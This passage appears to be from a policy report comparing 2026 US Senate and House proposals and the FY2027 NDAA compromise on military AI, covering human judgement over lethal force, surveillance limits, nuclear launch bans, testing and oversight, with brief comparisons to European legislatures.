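Slotkin would let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban on autonomous killing in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon makes no more errors than a trained human operator. Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons that the Secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and that a person supervises continuously, provided Congress has been notified and does not object. Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding a fully autonomous weapon until Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*.

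When Congress does nothing, which is common, the weapon could go ahead under the Coons–Reed exemption but not under Gillibrand's bill. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that he preferred an affirmative vote where civilians' lives are at stake. The objection is that a vote could take months during a war. Gillibrand's bill partly addresses this by excluding defensive and semi-autonomous systems, which include most of the weapons that have to react within seconds.

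Slotkin's error-rate test is the most precise standard in any of the bills because an auditor could check it against a number. But it compares rates, not totals, so a weapon could pass and still make more mistakes than human operators do by attacking many more targets. The Pentagon would also have to measure how often its own operators are wrong before it could apply the test.

Schiff's bill is the most specific on surveillance. It bans profiling people "solely" for constitutionally protected activities. An analyst who used purchased phone records to find people at a demonstration would probably breach that ban, unless she had another reason to look for them. The bill also covers Pentagon help to other federal agencies, so another department could not ask the military to run the search. According to MeriTalk, the bill also bans acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections.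 But the government considers its purchases from data brokers lawful, so this second ban might not stop them, much as OpenAI's first contract terms did not.

Only Gillibrand's bill is known to put duties on the labs. A supplier would have three days to tell the Pentagon about a security breach, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report concerning behaviour by a model. Most of the arrangements of 2026 did not legally require labs to account for themselves, as this bill would. But the labs would report to the Pentagon, which is their customer, and a lab may see too little of its model's behaviour on a classified network to have anything to report. No other senator had joined the bill when Gillibrand announced it.

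None of the published comparisons describes a clause that protects a supplier from punishment for setting limits, although such punishment was part of the reason for the bills. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the Coons–Reed bill as following the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies. A statutory ban would help such a company indirectly, because if no supplier may provide a model for autonomous killing, the Secretary has nothing to gain by replacing one that refuses.

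Critics also asked how anyone would enforce these rules. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that a ban achieves little if violators get only a reprimand. He also pointed out that Gillibrand's bill would let an under secretary such as Emil Michael, an enthusiast for military AI, approve some of the most dangerous uses. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in her bill and Slotkin's "very strict", but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

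### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's language on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly and Subramanyam's. The Republican majority accepted this language in the base text, the version from which a committee starts its debate. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that a controversial provision would not have made it into the base text.

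The framework has seven main parts:

- **Human judgement:** commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which includes understanding the situation in which the weapon operates.
- **Means to stop:** they must be able to intervene or end an attack, with a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control.
- **Records:** the system must keep the data and logic behind its choice of targets and give its controllers enough information to monitor it.
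- **Review and testing:** the Pentagon must review a system before it fields it, sort it into one of two tiers by risk, and test it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- **Training:** operators must learn to question, override and disengage the system.
- **Incident repository:** the Pentagon must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Prohibitions:** AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, or carry out certain domestic surveillance.

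Much of this comes from Directive 3000.09, but putting it in statute matters because the Secretary can rewrite the directive. President Trump had ordered a rewrite five days before the committee finished. The new law would override that order wherever the order removed humans from decisions to kill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee also dropped the waiver in Slotkin's bill, from which it had borrowed, so its draft is stricter on this point.

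The framework covers AI that the military uses in targeting as well as weapons that choose their own targets. At Minab, a record of the data and logic behind the recommendation could have led investigators quickly to the outdated database entry. The record might not have saved the school, because the draft sets no minimum time or effort for checking a target. Just Security questions whether an operator who has to approve hundreds of recommendations on a tight schedule can exercise independent judgement. It cites Airwars' count of 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an average of 425 a day. None of the Senate bills limits the pace of an air campaign, and none systematically requires the Pentagon to assess the likely harm to civilians before it deploys an AI system.

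"Appropriate levels of human judgment" also remains a vague legal standard. González thought the same words in Slotkin's bill were a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. The committee's definition of ultimate human responsibility improves on the directive, since a court or an auditor could at least ask whether an operator was able to stop an attack. Neither text specifies whether an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a target has used enough judgment.

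The surveillance terms are weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. But the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, and Just Security says they cover "certain" surveillance activities. If the draft keeps the exception in Slotkin's bill for spying with a legal reason, Pentagon lawyers could argue that because buying phone records is legal, searching them is allowed.

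The nuclear ban is clearer but covers only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to also keep AI out of nuclear targeting, so a model could still help choose what a missile would hit.

The framework relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The committee wants the office to test AI systems as well, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Testing software against an adaptive enemy takes engineers, test ranges and repeated trials, and labs release new versions every few months. After the cut, the office would have to test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly. A system could then meet the legal requirement with a test that would miss its worst failures.

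The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robots and autonomous systems. The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), likewise lists a policy of "maximizing autonomy" among its purposes. Its sponsors argue that "speed must be matched with care", because China and Russia are also adopting military AI quickly (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, 2026). This support for military AI probably made the bill easier for Republicans to accept. The committee also adopted a proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton to study whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' own skills.

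The committee advanced the bill by a vote of 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it contained his provision. He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran, and said Congress could not write "another blank check".

### The House version and the compromise of 8 December

The House's own NDAA, passed on 22 July, left much more to the Pentagon. Representative Sara Jacobs proposed two of its sections. One would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The other would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and audits, but would let the department write those rules.

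The House wanted the rules to cover more systems than the Senate did. Its update would extend to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. This would include a model that ranks buildings as targets for an officer to approve, which the current directive does not count as an autonomous weapon. Negotiators could therefore have combined the House's broader scope with the Senate's firmer duties, or the Senate's narrower scope with the House's weaker duties.

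On 17 July, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a bill for a firmer rule, which would require human judgement in any intentionally lethal strike, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The bill would exempt missile defence, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The matter was apparently still open in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits in the final act.

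On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text. It said the text was based on its own June bill and the bill the House had passed, and did not mention a vote by the full Senate. If the Senate never voted on its version, as this suggests, most senators had no chance to amend the AI framework before a small group negotiated over it. Jack Reed, one of the two senators who released the text, co-wrote the bill behind the framework, which is a reason to expect that some of the framework survived.

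It is not confirmed how much did. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, include these sections that bear on AI or testing:

- deputy directors for the operational testing office, and the availability of its annual reports (section 212)
- a repository for tests and evaluations, and regional test hubs (section 217)
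- an alternative way to test certain weapons programmes (section 218)
- requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships (section 226)
- a pilot programme on data security for AI systems (section 234)

None of these headings concerns human judgement over force, domestic surveillance or nuclear launch. This is weak evidence that negotiators removed those provisions, because the Senate had put its framework in Title XVI and the House had put its AI provisions mainly in Title XV. The test repository is separate from the Senate's proposed repository of AI failures, whose fate is also unconfirmed. The sections on the testing office do not show whether it will keep its money, which depends on the funding tables and the separate appropriations bill.

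On 8 December, both chambers still had to pass the compromise and the president had to sign it. Just Security notes that such bills usually pass in December or January and that vetoes are relatively uncommon. The administration's attitude to limits on AI was mixed. Hegseth wanted models free of "ideological constraints", but according to NOTUS, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war.

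### Parliaments elsewhere

The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the United States, but its AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, because the member states kept responsibility for national security. A lab that also sells its model to the public in Europe must still meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. European regulators can therefore question the lab about the model's general risks, but not about how an army uses it.

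Mistral, a leading French lab, supplies the French armed forces. The French parliament votes on the defence budget and a multi-year military programme, but not on individual contracts. Members who report for its finance committees can demand documents from the ministry, except those covered by defence secrecy. That exception could easily cover the terms of use for a model on a classified network.

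Germany's parliament has more say before the government signs a contract. By long-standing practice, the defence ministry submits purchases above €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee. The $200 million ceilings of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements would have exceeded that threshold, but the initial commitments of about $2 million each would not. The committee mainly considers price and need, but its members learn of large contracts in time to object.

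British ministers can sign defence contracts without a vote in Parliament. The Commons Defence Committee can question them, and the National Audit Office can examine the spending, usually afterwards. The rules on human control of AI weapons are ministry policy, as they are in the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, so Parliament has little power over that company's agreements with the Pentagon.

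### Speed and secrecy

The case for leaving limits on military AI to legislatures is that no other body can give them the same authority. A lab's red line covers only its own models, and the company can change it at any time. The next Secretary can rewrite a directive. A statute applies to every supplier and administration until a majority votes to change it, and the members who voted for it have to answer to voters.

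Slotkin's three prohibitions went from a new bill to a bipartisan committee draft in under three months, although the usual criticism is that Congress is too slow. The compromise text came out more than nine months after Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. Most of that delay followed the committee draft, because Congress had attached the prohibitions to an act that it passes once a year. Between the designation and the compromise text, the United States fought a war with Iran, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, and the president ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons.

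The slowness of legislation matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons stays current when a lab releases a new model, but testing standards become outdated, so Congress has to leave their details to somebody who can revise them. The Senate draft delegates some of that work by directing the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations on the chain of command. This solves the problem of speed, but it lets the department write part of the rule meant to restrain it.

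Secrecy is the harder problem. In June the head of the Pentagon's AI office gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security, the official said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days of the Iran war. Cleared members of the defence committees may have known this from closed briefings, but other members and the voters learned of it only because of the lawsuit.

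Congress can decide whether a machine may order a strike without seeing any particular strike, so secrecy is a poor reason not to write rules. But secrecy does make the rules hard to enforce, so the Senate's requirements to keep targeting records and collect information on incidents may do more for accountability than its bans, provided that congressional staff and GAO can read the files. If only the Pentagon can search them, Congress will still depend on officials to tell it what to ask about. Schiff's confidential channels for whistleblowers would give Congress another source of information. Congress could also withhold a system's funding until the testing office certified that the system worked and that a person could stop it, much as the Senate draft withholds travel from officials who miss their objectives.
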